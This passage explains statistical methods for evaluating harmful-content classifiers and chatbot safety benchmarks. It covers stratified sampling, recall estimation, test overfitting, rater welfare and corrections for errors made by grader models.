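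Reading only the unflagged messages can also overestimate recall, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns. In moderation, this can happen when an evaluator counts every flagged message as harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented classifier flags 17,900 messages and misses 2,000 harmful ones, which would suggest a recall of 90%. But only 8,000 of the flagged messages are harmful, so the true recall is 80%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) therefore estimates recall from samples of both what a search retrieved and what it missed or correctly left out.

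### Sampling by score

A classifier that ranks texts reasonably well can make the sampling more efficient. The evaluator divides the unflagged messages into bands by score, samples each band separately and multiplies the share of harmful messages in each sample by the size of its band. With 1,000 labels in the million-message example, a typical result would be:

| Score | Unflagged messages | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated misses |
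|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 10,910 | 100 | 18 | 1,964 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 50,700 | 200 | 5 | 1,268 |
| Below 0.2 | 931,400 | 700 | 1 | 1,331 |

The estimates total 4,563, compared with a true figure of 4,000. The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically is from the true figure, is about 1,240, compared with 1,990 for a plain random sample of the same size. A plain sample would need about 2,600 labels to be as precise. The bands also show roughly how many misses a lower threshold would catch.

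Most of the labels still have to go to the lowest band, and a single harmful message there changes the total by 1,331. The evaluator must also weight the results, because dividing the 24 harmful messages by the 1,000 labelled would give a miss rate of 2.4%, six times the true rate.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) used simulations on Civil Comments to compare ways of dividing texts into bands and sampling from each band for labelling. The best method reduced the labelling needed by up to half, and the worst did no better than random sampling. The paper recommends bands that contain equal numbers of texts, with a small pilot sample to decide how many labels each band needs.

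*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly uses a risk score to make risky content more likely to be sampled. A separate labelling step then determines whether the content breaks the rules, and weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. Because the score never serves as a label, a low-scoring text can still count as harmful.

Skipping review of the lowest-scoring messages saves a lot of work but hides any misses among them. Lin and colleagues treated 4,668 messages as harmless because Perspective API scored them below about 0.04. In a trial, that rule missed only one of 48 toxic messages, but with so small a sample, the true share of toxic messages it misses could be as high as 11%.

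### Cherry-picking and overfitting

Choosing the worst examples is reasonable when the aim is to show that a failure exists. A company whose filter fails on a curated set will probably object to that choice, and the objection is fair if the critics go on to claim that the filter fails often or that a rival is better.

The best defence of a curated set is to publish how the team searched for examples as well as what it found. A team might report that it read 20,000 unflagged messages, found 80 that looked harmful and confirmed 52 with raters. Zheng and colleagues describe their 110 messages as carefully selected but don't report how many they read to find them. Publishing the candidates that raters rejected would also let readers judge how strict the raters were.

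Once a set is public, developers can train on it. Röttger and colleagues suggest writing extra training examples that resemble the tests a classifier failed. This is a sensible way to fix a weakness, but the classifier may learn the style of the tests without getting better at detecting real hate speech. HateCheck has been online for almost six years, so recent language models may have seen it in training, which could explain some of their 95% accuracy.

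Changing a threshold can also overfit. If a developer lowers it until the filter catches every example in a set, the lowest-scoring example determines the setting for everyone's messages. The developer can test the new threshold more fairly by holding back half of the examples when choosing it and then measuring false flags again.

*AILuminate* has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 for the official test, drawn at random from the same pool. MLCommons keeps the official ones secret and holds further prompts in reserve. If a chatbot does much better on the old prompts than on fresh ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the test. Outsiders can't check whether the hidden prompts are any good, so MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set to give some idea of them.

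### Raters and readers

People have to read a lot of abuse to build a set like this. If 20 people judge each of 200 harmful texts, they do 4,000 readings in total. The rating rule can reduce that number. If a text needs 18 of the 20 votes, it fails once three people dissent, and nobody else has to read it.

Pay and working conditions vary widely. Hartmann and colleagues cite reports of outsourced moderators who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and suffer serious mental health problems. Röttger and colleagues paid HateCheck's annotators £16 an hour, about 50% above the local living wage, and also paid them for time spent in training and meetings. Raters should know what they will be reading before they agree, and be able to skip a text or stop without losing pay. Those who read messages about self-harm also need someone to talk to.

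Readers of the results rarely need the full texts. A general description is enough for many findings, and Röttger and colleagues masked a letter in each slur. Other researchers need the complete set so they can check it, but it can also help people get harmful messages past a filter. Lin and colleagues decided to release theirs to people who fill in a request form. If the messages are real, their writers may also be identifiable. Rewriting the messages protects the writers better, but the evaluator then has to score and label the new versions.

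### When the grader misses harm

Large evaluations of chatbots produce too many replies for people to read, so another model usually grades them, and that model also makes mistakes. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) found that its grader, Llama Guard, agreed with the majority verdict of three people on 70.4% of 1,320 replies.

For *AILuminate*, MLCommons replaced the single grader with a group of models and tuned it to let as few harmful replies through as possible, which led to a high rate of false flags. MLCommons identified grading errors as the largest source of uncertainty it had observed, and they could make a chatbot's plausible range span several grades. The benchmark grades chatbots relative to reference models scored by the same grader, so some of the error cancels out, unless the grader judges one chatbot's style less accurately than another's.

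A later MLCommons benchmark had a similar problem. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) compared a group of grading models with human labels and found that the models tended to label safe replies unsafe.

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes each kind of error can try to correct the headline result. If a grader has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and flags a share $g$ of all replies, the true share of harmful replies is

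$$\frac{g-f}{r-f}.$$

If a hypothetical grader catches 84% of harmful replies, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones and flags 9% of all replies, then about 5% of the replies are harmful.

The correction works only if the error rates come from replies like the ones in the evaluation. Suppose people had checked mostly borderline replies and found that the grader wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. Using 30% instead of 5% in the formula would give a negative share of harmful replies, which is impossible. The evaluator therefore needs error rates from a random sample of replies, including many that the grader passed as safe.
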